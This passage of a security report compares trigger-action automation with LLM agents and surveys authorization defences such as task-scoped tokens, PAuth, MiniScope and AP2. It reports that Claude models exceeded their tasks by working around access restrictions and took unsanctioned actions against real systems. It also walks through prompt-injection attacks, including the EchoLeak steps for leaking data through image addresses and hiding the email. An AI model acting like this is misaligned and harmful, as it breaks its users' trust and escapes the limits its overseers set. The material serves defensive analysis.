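| Source-action pairs | One for each trigger and action | 100, with ten sources and ten actions |
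| What can an outsider influence? | When the rule runs and what data it carries | Also which action follows, and its details |

The methods for checking rules would give a correct but nearly useless answer for an agent. The secrecy labels would flag any agent with a private source and a public action. A search like iRuler's would have to allow every tool call at every step, because an agent "can call any tool at any time" (Kim, Choi and Lee, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, 2025). A person can still check the list of tools, and removing one of the ten actions removes ten pairs whatever the model does.

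Letting a model choose the steps can also prevent some accidents. A rule that posts every new photo to Flickr will post a picture of a passport, but an agent asked to share holiday photos would probably leave it out.

### When an outsider chooses the action

If a stranger's email sets off the bill-saving rule, the rule does only what its author wrote. A prompt injection lets the stranger choose the action too, even without knowing which tools the user has linked. The stranger can write an email asking for "any recent password resets", and the model can work out how to find them.

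The text can come through a bank payment as well as by email. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send someone €0.02 with an instruction in the payment's description field. When the recipient later asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the instruction and could then deliver a personalized phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, found the flaw during testing. A trigger-action rule that logged payments in a spreadsheet would only have copied the instruction into a cell.

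In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a smart-home agent. A guest was allowed to leave messages but not to unlock the door. The owner asked the agent to read the guests' messages, one of which contained an instruction to open the front door immediately. The attack remained highly feasible even against SecAlign, which trains models to resist injected instructions. The researchers had put the owner's request and the guest's text into one prompt, so the result mainly shows what can happen when a system doesn't keep different people's words separate.

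Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. This finding doesn't show that any assistant obeyed them.

An outsider may be able to misdirect an agent without giving it any instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, where the attacker supplies false information and the agent acts on it while trying to help. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, but the agent finds a fake guide that installs malware. A forged electricity bill with the attacker's account number would work similarly. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none, because only the account number is wrong. People who pay by hand also fall for forged bills, so the problem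 is not unique to agents.

### A leak through an image address

The attack on IFTTT that hid a parking location in an invisible image's address has a close counterpart in AI assistants. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files, leak what it read. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*:

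1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. It contains instructions for Copilot, phrased as a request to the employee so that Microsoft's filter for injected prompts doesn't recognize them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details from the documents.
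4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, with the details in it, to the attacker's server.

The attack had to get past two more defences. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The program that displayed the answers blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers used an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch other addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

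Copilot could pass data to an outsider by displaying an answer, even though it couldn't send email by itself. Someone checking only its list of tools might have missed this. An agent with read-only access can therefore still leak data if the program around it loads images from outside addresses.

On IFTTT, the victim had to install the attacker's rule, and the hidden code could leak only the data that the rule handled. With Copilot, the attacker only had to send an email, and could then try to steal any email or file that the employee was allowed to open.

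Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details that June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was "real-world" only in the sense that it worked on a real product.

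The same kind of leak can happen without an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so an agent can give away data just by opening a link whose address contains it. Anthropic tried to prevent this in its assistant, Claude, by letting the page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. An attacker then can't simply ask Claude to add private details to the end of an address. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that Ayush Paul had nevertheless found a flaw in this design.

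### How often do the attacks work?

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing fixed and model-chosen chains. The researchers connected agents to ten working MCP servers with 122 tools for email, files, databases, cloud systems and other services. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious instructions with plausible reasons attached. The researchers combined each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious instructions, giving 500 attacks on each model in each of two modes. The model chose each tool call after seeing the result of the last in one mode, and wrote a complete plan first in the other.

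| Model | Attacks that worked when the model chose step by step | Attacks that worked when it planned first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Deepseek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, but attacks still succeeded most of the time, probably because a model could depart from its plan when it read something new. A trigger-action platform enforces a rule's chain, so an email cannot add a step to it. Most of a rule's protection therefore seems to come from this enforcement, and much less from someone having chosen the steps in advance.

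Zhang and colleagues tested the models without any added defences, so the rates don't describe a well-protected product. Even so, the models sometimes identified requests that could cause irreversible damage and prompted for confirmation, especially when planning.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), the user only wants the agent to read a web page, while the attacker wants it to change who belongs to a Slack workspace. The attack works like this:

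1. The web page claims that the agent needs two codes from someone's inbox.
2. Text in the inbox leads the agent to an address that the attacker controls.
3. The page at that address shows a fake error message and presents the Slack change as the way to fix it.

Reading a page, searching an inbox and opening a link are all normal actions for an agent. A monitor that checks each call separately might not flag anything until the last step.

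*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with attacks that used chains of written skills. The attacks caused the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). The success rate ranged from 54.8% to 90.3% across combinations of model and action type, but each combination had only about 30 attempts.

The hijacked agents also kept doing their users' work. When the attack aimed at an external transfer, it succeeded in 86.7% of attempts on GPT-5.4, while the agent's score on its proper tasks fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%. A user who sees that the agent has paid the right electricity bill therefore can't conclude that it did nothing else. Another attack made agents repeat work needlessly, so that they processed 2 to 36 times as much text, and the user might notice only a larger bill for using the agent.

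Simpler attacks succeed much less often against some current products. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) tested whether instructions in a project's README file could get coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to run malicious code. Most of these attacks failed, and Kimi identified the fake formatting as the attack. The agents were more vulnerable when text from a tool reached the model as though the user had written it. An attack of this kind, involving a phishing email, succeeded on all six agents listed, including those that had resisted the simpler version.

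These results are compatible because models have learned to ignore crude instructions in a file but are still vulnerable to instructions that give a plausible reason or appear to come from the user. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until it works, so the success rate of the better attacks is probably the more useful guide for someone deciding whether to link a bank account to an agent.

### Gaining new authority midway

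If the bill-saving rule receives an email containing a password, it can only save the password to the drive, whereas an agent could also use it to log in. An agent may also need to gain new access to complete its task. To find the electricity bill, for example, it might have to create an account on the electricity company's website, and it would then hold a login that didn't exist when the user approved the task.

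Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* why ordinary checks can miss this. In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The agent has permission to order it, the price is right, and the provider confirms delivery. But the server arrives with administrator rights and access to outside networks. The purchase passes every check because none of them covers what the new server can do.

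A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from gaining new access that is free. In another of their examples, an agent allowed only one helper signs up for four free ones under different names. A refund may not solve the problem either, because the agent can still have a working credential after the money is returned. The caps and payee lists that protect a customer's regular bill payments would miss all of these cases.

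Zhu and Wang propose that a separate program receive any new credential. It would check with the provider what the credential allows, compare that with the limits of the task, and make any permitted calls itself without showing the credential to the agent. In a test, their design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote these sequences themselves, so the test shows that the checks work as designed but doesn't measure how often agents acquire excessive access in practice. The design also depends on the provider accurately reporting what it has supplied.

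Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exceeded its tasks with no attacker present, including by working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. These cases had minimal real-world impact, but they contradict Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents exceed their tasks only when an attacker prompts them.

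### Passing authority to other agents

When one rule sets off another, it passes on an event and perhaps some data, but not its permissions, so the second rule can still perform only its own action. An agent that gives part of its task to a sub-agent may also give it its token. Suppose the user's agent asks a sub-agent to read the electricity bill and gives it the same token the agent uses for everything. If text in the bill hijacks the sub-agent, the attacker can also use the bank connection, even though reading the bill didn't require it.

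In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three common software frameworks for building agents. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limited what a hijacked agent or sub-agent could do with the tools it had. Developers can add their own limits, and none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does somewhat better because its July 2026 rules restrict each token to a particular server, but they don't require a token's permissions to narrow each time one agent delegates to another.

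The researchers then simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them with a shared token, but an average of 1.5 when a go-between issued a new, narrower token for each subtask. A large difference was expected, because the researchers gave the shared token access to everything. The more useful result is that the number of actions a narrow token allows depends on the subtask and doesn't grow when the company adds more tools. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

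Narrow tokens don't solve the whole problem, because the main agent still reads what the sub-agent writes. Ji and colleagues treat messages between agents as a separate route for confused deputy attacks. A hijacked sub-agent with no access to the bank could report the stranger's account number as the one on the electricity bill. The main agent might then use its own valid token to pay the stranger.

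### Do these figures exaggerate the danger?

On IFTTT, Cobb and colleagues flagged more than half of users' rules but judged that only a small share posed serious risks. It makes sense to discount the agent figure of 100 source-action pairs in the same way, since most would be harmless and an agent might never use them.

It makes less sense for the attack rates, which count unwanted actions that agents took in tests. Many flagged IFTTT rules were harmless because of the user's set-up, such as a cloud folder that nobody else could see. An attacker who controls an agent can change some of that set-up, for example by having the agent share the folder. The attacker can also look for the most damaging of the 100 pairs, whereas IFTTT users chose their rules for their own purposes.

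The attack rates need a different downward adjustment, because they assume that a well-written attack reaches the agent. Suppose that one email in 100,000 contained such an attack and that 85% of the attacks worked. Someone whose agent read 50 emails a day would suffer a successful attack about once every six years. Among a million such users, there would be roughly 155,000 successful attacks a year. The one in 100,000 is invented, as there don't seem to be good figures for the real frequency.

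There also seems to be no study of agents in ordinary use comparable to the one by Cobb and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own monitoring of its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes the findings, reports that sub-agents' permissions escalated in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and that unauthorized data transfers occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures don't contradict the attack rates, because they count individual responses rather than tasks, which may each need dozens of responses, and because presumably few of the responses involved an attacker.

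How often agents overreach also depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, that found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of one hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had turned on internet access for that test, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent would overreach on an everyday task such as paying a bill.

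Banks see agents in ordinary use, but many of them can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, as Mills reported. They therefore may not be able to supply the missing figures.

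## Can an agent's access be limited to a single task?

A service can limit the harm from a hijacked platform or agent by carrying out only the requests that the user's rule or task needs. Fernandes and colleagues designed a way to do this for automation platforms in 2017, and Sharma and colleagues designed one for AI agents in 2026. Both require a lot from the services, and some less ambitious options are closer to everyday use.

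### A token for one rule

Fernandes and colleagues split the automation platform in two. A cloud service runs the rules, as IFTTT's servers do, but nobody has to trust it. An app on the user's phone handles her logins and sets up her rules. The researchers expected independent developers to write these apps, so the company running the cloud wouldn't control them.

To set up the rule that saves electricity bills to her drive, the user and her app take these steps:

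1. She links her email and her drive through the app, logging in and consenting once at each service. Each service gives the app a transfer token, which can only obtain narrower tokens. The app never sends it to the cloud.
2. She picks the trigger, a new bill from the electricity company. The app shows the email service its transfer token and receives a token for this trigger alone. It also receives a certificate that lets others check the email service's signatures.
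3. She picks the action, uploading a file. The app sends the drive provider its transfer token, the email service's certificate, the names of the trigger and the action, and details such as the folder. The drive provider records all this and issues a token that works only for this rule.
4. The app uploads the two narrow tokens to the cloud, along with a description of the rule.

When a bill arrives, the email service sends the cloud a signed statement with the trigger's name, its data, the time and an expiry period. The cloud passes the statement and the rule-specific token to the drive provider. Before saving anything, the drive provider checks that the token exists, the signature is genuine, and the statement is current and newer than the last one. It also checks that the trigger, the action and the action's details match what the app registered.

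An attacker who took over the cloud could not delete files with these tokens, and could not swap the bill for malware without breaking the signature. The attacker also could not access the bank account, because no rule uses it. But the attacker could still read each bill as it passed through, or stop the rule from running. Fernandes and colleagues suggest encryption as a future way to keep the bills private, but do not try to prevent an attacker from stopping the rule.

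Some triggers need an extra check because the platform evaluates the condition itself. For example, a weather service may report only the current temperature, and the platform decides whether it is above 80 degrees. A malicious platform could skip the comparison and forward a genuine signed reading of 60. The app therefore registers the condition with the action's service, which tests it again. Simple comparisons like this were enough for all 24 connectors the researchers examined. Filter code that rewrites the data would presumably be harder to support, because the result would no longer match the signed statement.

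### Why the transfer token matters

The transfer token spares the user a new consent screen for every rule. Choosing a trigger and an action in the app counts as consent to those two functions.

A thief who stole the transfer token could use it to get a narrow token for any function it covers. But the transfer token stays encrypted on the user's phone, so an attacker would have to break into phones one at a time instead of stealing everyone's tokens from the platform.

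Fernandes and colleagues built a prototype with their own to-do list and email service. The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run of a rule. Throughput fell by 2.5%, from about 96.5 to 94.0 requests a second, which is less than the ordinary variation in their measurements. Each rule needed about 3.5 kilobytes of extra storage. These overheads wouldn't matter to someone saving a bill, but the need to change the services is a serious drawback.

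### Checking each call against the task

A rule tells each service exactly which trigger and action to expect. A task in ordinary words doesn't, so each service has to work that out. Sharma and colleagues call their design for this PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth works like this:

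1. The user reviews the task and signs it, so the agent can't alter the text. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. The program gets the balance from Citi, tests whether it is over $1,000, and pays a quarter of it to Citi.
3. Ordinary software removes every part of the program that has no effect on the payment. The remainder, called a slice, describes the one call Chase should expect: a payment to Citi of exactly a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
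4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a piece of data that contains the value, a record of how Citi produced it, and Citi's signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, divides it by four, and compares the amount and payee with the request. They match, so Chase makes the payment.

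If a hijacked agent tried to send $301, or $300 to a different person, Chase would ask the user whether she wanted that exact payment.

Only the translation in step 2 uses a language model. If the model repeatedly fails to produce a valid program, the service asks the user before authorizing anything. Sharma and colleagues say nobody can inject text into this model, because it doesn't read emails or web pages. But it does receive the tool specifications of every connected server, and a malicious server might use these to inject text.

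### How well did PAuth work?

The researchers assembled 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping, mostly from AgentDojo, a widely used set of security tests for agents. They also wrote 634 bad calls, which changed an amount or payee, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and flagged all 634 bad calls. The service then asked the user about each flagged call, so a person who clicked "yes" without reading would have let it through.

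The perfect score on tasks also depended on rewording some of them. One task was originally to update a rent payment, but its instructions didn't include the new rent, so the researchers added it. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without the user's approval, and the other 29 needed it.

A service that has a correct slice can catch a changed amount with simple arithmetic. Translating a task into slices is harder. GPT-4.1 translated every fully specified task correctly, as did three other models on the subsets they were tested on, and two of the researchers checked all 100 sets of slices by hand. These results are encouraging, but they are limited because the tasks were clear and the services were mock-ups with invented data.

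Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would almost always cause an unnecessary question, because a mistaken slice is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. The argument is convincing for attacks, but less so for accidental misreadings. If the agent and the bank's model both misread a task in the same way, the wrong payment would match the wrong slice.

The design also assumes that the user reads every task carefully before signing it and that each service reports its own data truthfully. Every service involved sees the whole task, so a bank could learn that the user had also asked the agent to email her doctor.

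It is also unclear what prevents repeated payments. The researchers say that no permission remains after the task ends, but the checks they describe don't include counting calls, and they don't list repeats as a kind of bad call. A second identical payment might match the same slice.

### Rules and tasks compared

Both groups of researchers assume that the program in the middle may be dishonest, and both have services demand signed evidence before they act.

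| | Rule-specific tokens | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted program | The platform's cloud service | The agent |
| What the user approves | A trigger and an action from a menu | A task in her own words |
| How a service learns what to expect | The user's app tells it | Its own language model translates the task |
| Evidence | A signed statement that the trigger occurred | Signed values that show where amounts and payees came from |
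| If a check fails | The service refuses | The service asks the user |

A rule is already formal, so a service can compare it directly with a request. A task must first be translated into a formal specification, and that step can introduce errors that rule-specific tokens avoid. But PAuth can handle payments whose amounts aren't known at the start.

### $120, $121 and a forged bill

The user's task is to pay the electricity bill that came by email if it is under $150. PAuth would handle this most easily if the electricity company offered a tool that returned a signed statement of how much she owed and which account to pay. The bank's slice would then be a payment of that amount to that account, provided the amount was under $150. If the company reported $120, the bank would accept a payment of $120 but reject one of $121, even though $121 is also under her limit.

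But her bill is an email written for a person to read. The email service could sign the text, but a model would still have to find the amount and the account number in it. PAuth treats a model's reading as unpredictable, so no value can match it, and the bank would ask her to approve the payment. To avoid this interruption, the agent could read the bill first and rewrite the task as "pay $120 to this account", with the new details highlighted. Once she had confirmed and signed this version, the bank would accept a $120 payment without asking her again, but would ask about any other amount.

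Suppose a stranger emails a convincing forged bill for $120 with the stranger's own account number. Rule-specific tokens wouldn't block it. If the email met the trigger's conditions, the email service would truthfully sign a statement that it had arrived, and the drive would save the bill. The harm would be small only because the token only allows saving files. A rule that paid whatever account the email named would send the money to the stranger, even though every signature was valid.

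PAuth would not detect the forgery either, but it would show the user the payment's amount and account number, either when the bank asked her to approve it or when she signed the rewritten task. If she didn't notice that the account number was wrong, the bank would pay the stranger.

Signed evidence shows where a value came from, but the value can still be false. Sharma and colleagues assume that each service accurately reports the data it is the authority on. An email service is the authority on what an email contains, but not on where payments to the electricity company should go.

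The user can avoid most of the danger by asking the agent to pay "the electricity company in my saved payees". The bank can then take the account number from its own records, which gives her the same protection as a payee list.

### Four less ambitious options

Some other ways of narrowing access need fewer changes or already have published standards. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) picks the smallest set of permissions from the scopes that services already offer. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that carries structured details, can specify an amount and a payee. Macaroons are tokens that a holder can restrict before passing them on. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes AP2, a Google system in which users sign "mandates" for purchases.

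| Option | Narrowest permission for the electricity bill | Who has to change |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Make a transfer, once | The agent's provider |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Pay $120 to this account | The bank and the agent's provider |
| Macaroons | Pay up to $150 to this account before midnight | The bank and whoever narrows the token |
| AP2 | Pay this $120 checkout, which the electricity company has signed | The electricity company, payment companies and the agent's provider |

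### Choosing the smallest set of existing scopes

MiniScope is a program that sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them, prompts the user to grant any she hasn't already, and blocks calls that those scopes don't cover. She can allow a scope once, for the current session or permanently.

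Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because several scopes may permit the same call, as with 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions. MiniScope assigns each scope *s* a weight c(s), the number of functions it opens up, and a variable x(s), which is 1 for a chosen scope and 0 otherwise. It minimizes the sum of c(s) × x(s) over all scopes, while ensuring that each planned call is covered by at least one chosen scope.

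Suppose an agent needs to read one email and send another, and that the "read" scope allows 20 functions, "send" allows 5 and "full access" allows 79. MiniScope would request "read" and "send" because together they allow 25 functions, far fewer than full access. If the email the agent read contained an instruction to delete that email, the agent would need another scope to comply, and the user would see an unexpected request.

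Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on the permission tables of ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, with requests that a language model wrote. MiniScope added between 1% and 7% to the running time. When the researchers instead asked leading commercial models to choose the permissions, the models found the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits, so MiniScope would still interrupt some people often.

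Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop an agent from making a permitted call with different details, such as another amount or payee.

The smallest set of permissions isn't always the safest. In Xu's BigQuery example, simply counting functions would favour a permission that can change data over a read-only one, because the read-only one covers more functions. Xu also notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set.

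Even so, limiting an agent's permissions by task can help much more than limiting them by the employee's role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares the two for agents acting for a company's employees. Role-based limits removed 27.9% of the possible harmful access, weighted by severity. Adding a classifier that chose permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. The researchers devised the measure themselves, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

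### Structured requests and tokens that holders can narrow

With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent could read the bill and then ask the bank for permission to pay $120 to a particular account. The bank would show the user those details and, if she agreed, issue a token limited to them, so a payment of $121 would fail. The user would still have to spot a forged account number, as she would with PAuth.

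The main limit is that every value has to be known when she consents. That rules out the Citi task until the agent has looked up the balance, but it matters less for an electricity bill, which the agent can read first.

Macaroons are bearer tokens with conditions attached, such as "the amount is at most $100". A service honours the token only if all the conditions hold. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition without asking the service. The holder combines the condition with the token's current signature to produce a new signature, then discards the old one. Someone who receives the narrower token can't recover the old signature, so they can't remove the condition.

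This would suit an agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent. The main agent could add "read only" and "this email only" to its token before passing it on, and text in the bill could not make the sub-agent exceed those limits. But a hijacked main agent could pass on the token without them. It would be safer for an app the user trusts to hold the broad token and give the agent only the narrow one, much as Fernandes and colleagues keep the transfer token away from the cloud.

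Like Rich Authorization Requests, macaroons can express only fixed conditions, so they suit limits such as "up to $150" better than "the exact amount on the bill".

### Signed payment mandates

AP2 brings the seller into the process. If the user is present and the electricity company supports AP2, a payment works roughly like this:

1. The company signs a checkout that states what she is buying and the price, $120.
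2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the company and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the signed checkout.
3. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows her the details. If she approves, the system signs the mandates.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The electricity company compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits.

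The agent can't reuse the mandates for a different checkout because the fingerprint wouldn't match. To pay $121, it would need a new checkout from the electricity company.

If the user won't be present, she signs "open" mandates that set limits in advance. The limits can include a budget and the payment methods the agent may use, according to AP2's overview. The mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase, and the companies check these against her limits.

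If a mandate's only limit were a $150 budget, the agent could still pay a dishonest seller who had signed their own checkout. AP2 lets developers define other kinds of limits, so a mandate that also limited payments to the electricity company could prevent this.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines what the signatures leave unprotected. False product information or a tampered tool can lead the agent to propose a bad purchase, which then receives valid signatures, so an attacker may not need to forge a mandate. The researchers listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one of the five ways they expected companies to set up AP2. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences, on their own test system.

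AP2 also tells agents not to present another open mandate until they have received a rejection for the last one, so that one approval doesn't lead to several purchases. A hijacked agent could ignore this instruction, so Aviv and colleagues add a security requirement that the companies checking mandates reject reused ones and enforce any total budget themselves.

Even when AP2 doesn't prevent a bad payment, it should make the dispute easier to settle. The mandates and receipts would show what the user approved, or at least the limits they set, and what the seller offered.

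### Do narrow permissions help when the model is fooled?

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested separately whether an attacker fools the model and whether the service then carries out the harmful request, two questions that tests of agents often combine. The experiment used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each model read a planted instruction and chose its next call. Hagverdiyev then submitted that same call under four kinds of permission, resetting the service each time. A model may choose differently each time it runs, so reusing the call ensured that any difference in the result came from the permissions.

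With a broad token, the service carried out harmful requests in 8.9% of cases for Qwen3 4B, the most resistant of the five models, and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, the least resistant. Across all five, it carried out 1,649 harmful actions in about 6,400 decisions. With tokens limited to the actions and resources the task needed, it carried out none. The models were tricked into making harmful calls just as often, but the service refused them.

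The zero is unsurprising, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for each scenario, and a service that enforces a correct list will refuse anything outside it. In practice, the list has to come from the user, a program such as MiniScope or a model that translates the task. The experiment doesn't measure how often any of these would get it wrong.

The comparison suggests that narrowing the token matters more than adding further checks, at least for this kind of attack. Two of the four set-ups added a check to the narrow token. One required proof that the sender held a secret key, and the other sent each decision to a separate policy program. Neither did better than the narrow token alone, which had already stopped every attack. A secret key would still help against token theft, which the comparison didn't include.

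The limits didn't block any tool calls that the tasks allowed. After a refusal, the models made a safe next choice 54% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the task correctly. In a smaller trial on six AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and none of 24 with narrow ones. The agent completed its task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with narrow ones, so the trial is weak evidence about whether narrow permissions make agents less useful.

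The narrow tokens in this experiment would block a payment to a stranger but not an overpayment to the right company, because they specified actions and resources but not amounts. They also didn't limit how many times a payment could be made. In an early pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the permissions allowed both. A bank could prevent this by marking each permission as used, but it would have to keep a record of past payments as well as a list of allowed ones.

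### Who has to change, and has anyone?

Rule-specific tokens work only if every service in a rule supports them, because the email service has to sign statements and the drive provider has to check them. Fernandes and colleagues tried to make this easy with a software library that lets developers protect a function by adding one line of code. For services that didn't change, they suggested a trusted go-between that would log in to the ordinary service and perform the new checks. But the go-between would hold broad tokens, so breaking into it could cause much the same harm as breaking into IFTTT.

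Nearly a decade later, neither IFTTT nor Zapier seems to have adopted the idea, since both still ask for permission when users connect an account, not for each rule.

PAuth faces a similar problem, and it also requires every service involved in a task to run a language model to translate that task. Each translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model and the kind of task. Services can join one at a time, but those that haven't joined don't check anything. For less sensitive services, Sharma and colleagues also suggest a go-between that holds the OAuth tokens. They tested PAuth on mock services and don't report any use with real accounts.

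MiniScope avoids this difficulty because it works with existing scopes and takes its permission tables from public documentation, so an agent's provider could adopt it without waiting for Google or Slack. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to real connectors and found six that requested more access than they needed. Correcting those would require no new technology.

Payment mandates have more commercial support but little documented use. Google released the first version of AP2 in 2025 and added payments without the user present in April 2026. In May, AP2 and a related protocol from Mastercard went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*. When Aviv and colleagues studied AP2 in August, they had to build their own system because no complete public one was available. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains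 that an agent can use mandates only if the seller declares support for AP2 and the agent's platform also supports them.

Other parts of the payments industry were still at an early stage that autumn. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported in September that Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks had published principles for purchases by agents, while payment companies were already going ahead with the technology. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was still developing a way for companies to see what a consumer had authorized an agent to do, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026).

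The gap extends beyond payments. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organizations are giving agents new abilities faster than they are improving controls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which a person could reliably trace an agent's actions to whoever authorized them, keep those actions within the delegated authority, and contest them afterwards.

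Payments will probably get task-level limits before email and file storage do. Card networks can set rules for all their members, and banks and sellers lose money in disputes that clearer records could settle. An email provider has less to gain from signing statements for a file storage provider to check, especially if the storage provider doesn't check them yet.

A bank could limit access on its own, though, by letting agents request permission for one payment of a stated amount to a saved payee and rejecting any second use of that permission. The email service and the electricity company wouldn't have to change anything. The limit would stop the $121 payment and the repeated $120 payment, and a forged bill could not redirect the money to an account the user hadn't saved.

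## Can tracking data or asking the user stop a harmful chain?

A bank that accepts only one $120 payment to a saved payee protects the user's money, but it can't stop her agent from emailing her bank statements to a stranger. The bank receives only a permitted request to read the statements, and the email service receives only a permitted request to send a message. Researchers have tried to break such chains by tracking where data came from, by giving the platform or agent less data, and by asking the user before a risky step.

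### Tracking data through a rule

Bastys and colleagues, who showed how filter code could leak a parking location through an image's web address, proposed two defences. The simpler one makes each rule either wholly private or wholly public, so no rule could both read the user's parking location and contact an outside server. This would also stop some legitimate rules, such as one that sends the location to an outside map service to fetch a map.

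The more precise defence tracks the data while the filter code runs. The tracker, which is based on an existing JavaScript tool, JSFlow, marks the location and anything the code computes from it as private. It can stop a marked value from reaching an address that an attacker controls while letting the rest of the rule run. The platform has to run the tracker, so this protects users from malicious rule authors but not from someone who has taken over the platform.

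Data is harder to track through a language model. A program that copies an email's subject into a message clearly hasn't used the email's body. A model reads the whole email, and any sentence in it may affect anything the model writes. Trackers for agents therefore usually assume that everything the model has read affects everything it does next.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels, much like the secrecy and integrity labels for IFTTT rules. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source, so if Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

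Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. It can block a payment that the model chose to make after reading untrusted text, or refuse to send a document to someone who isn't on the document's list of readers.

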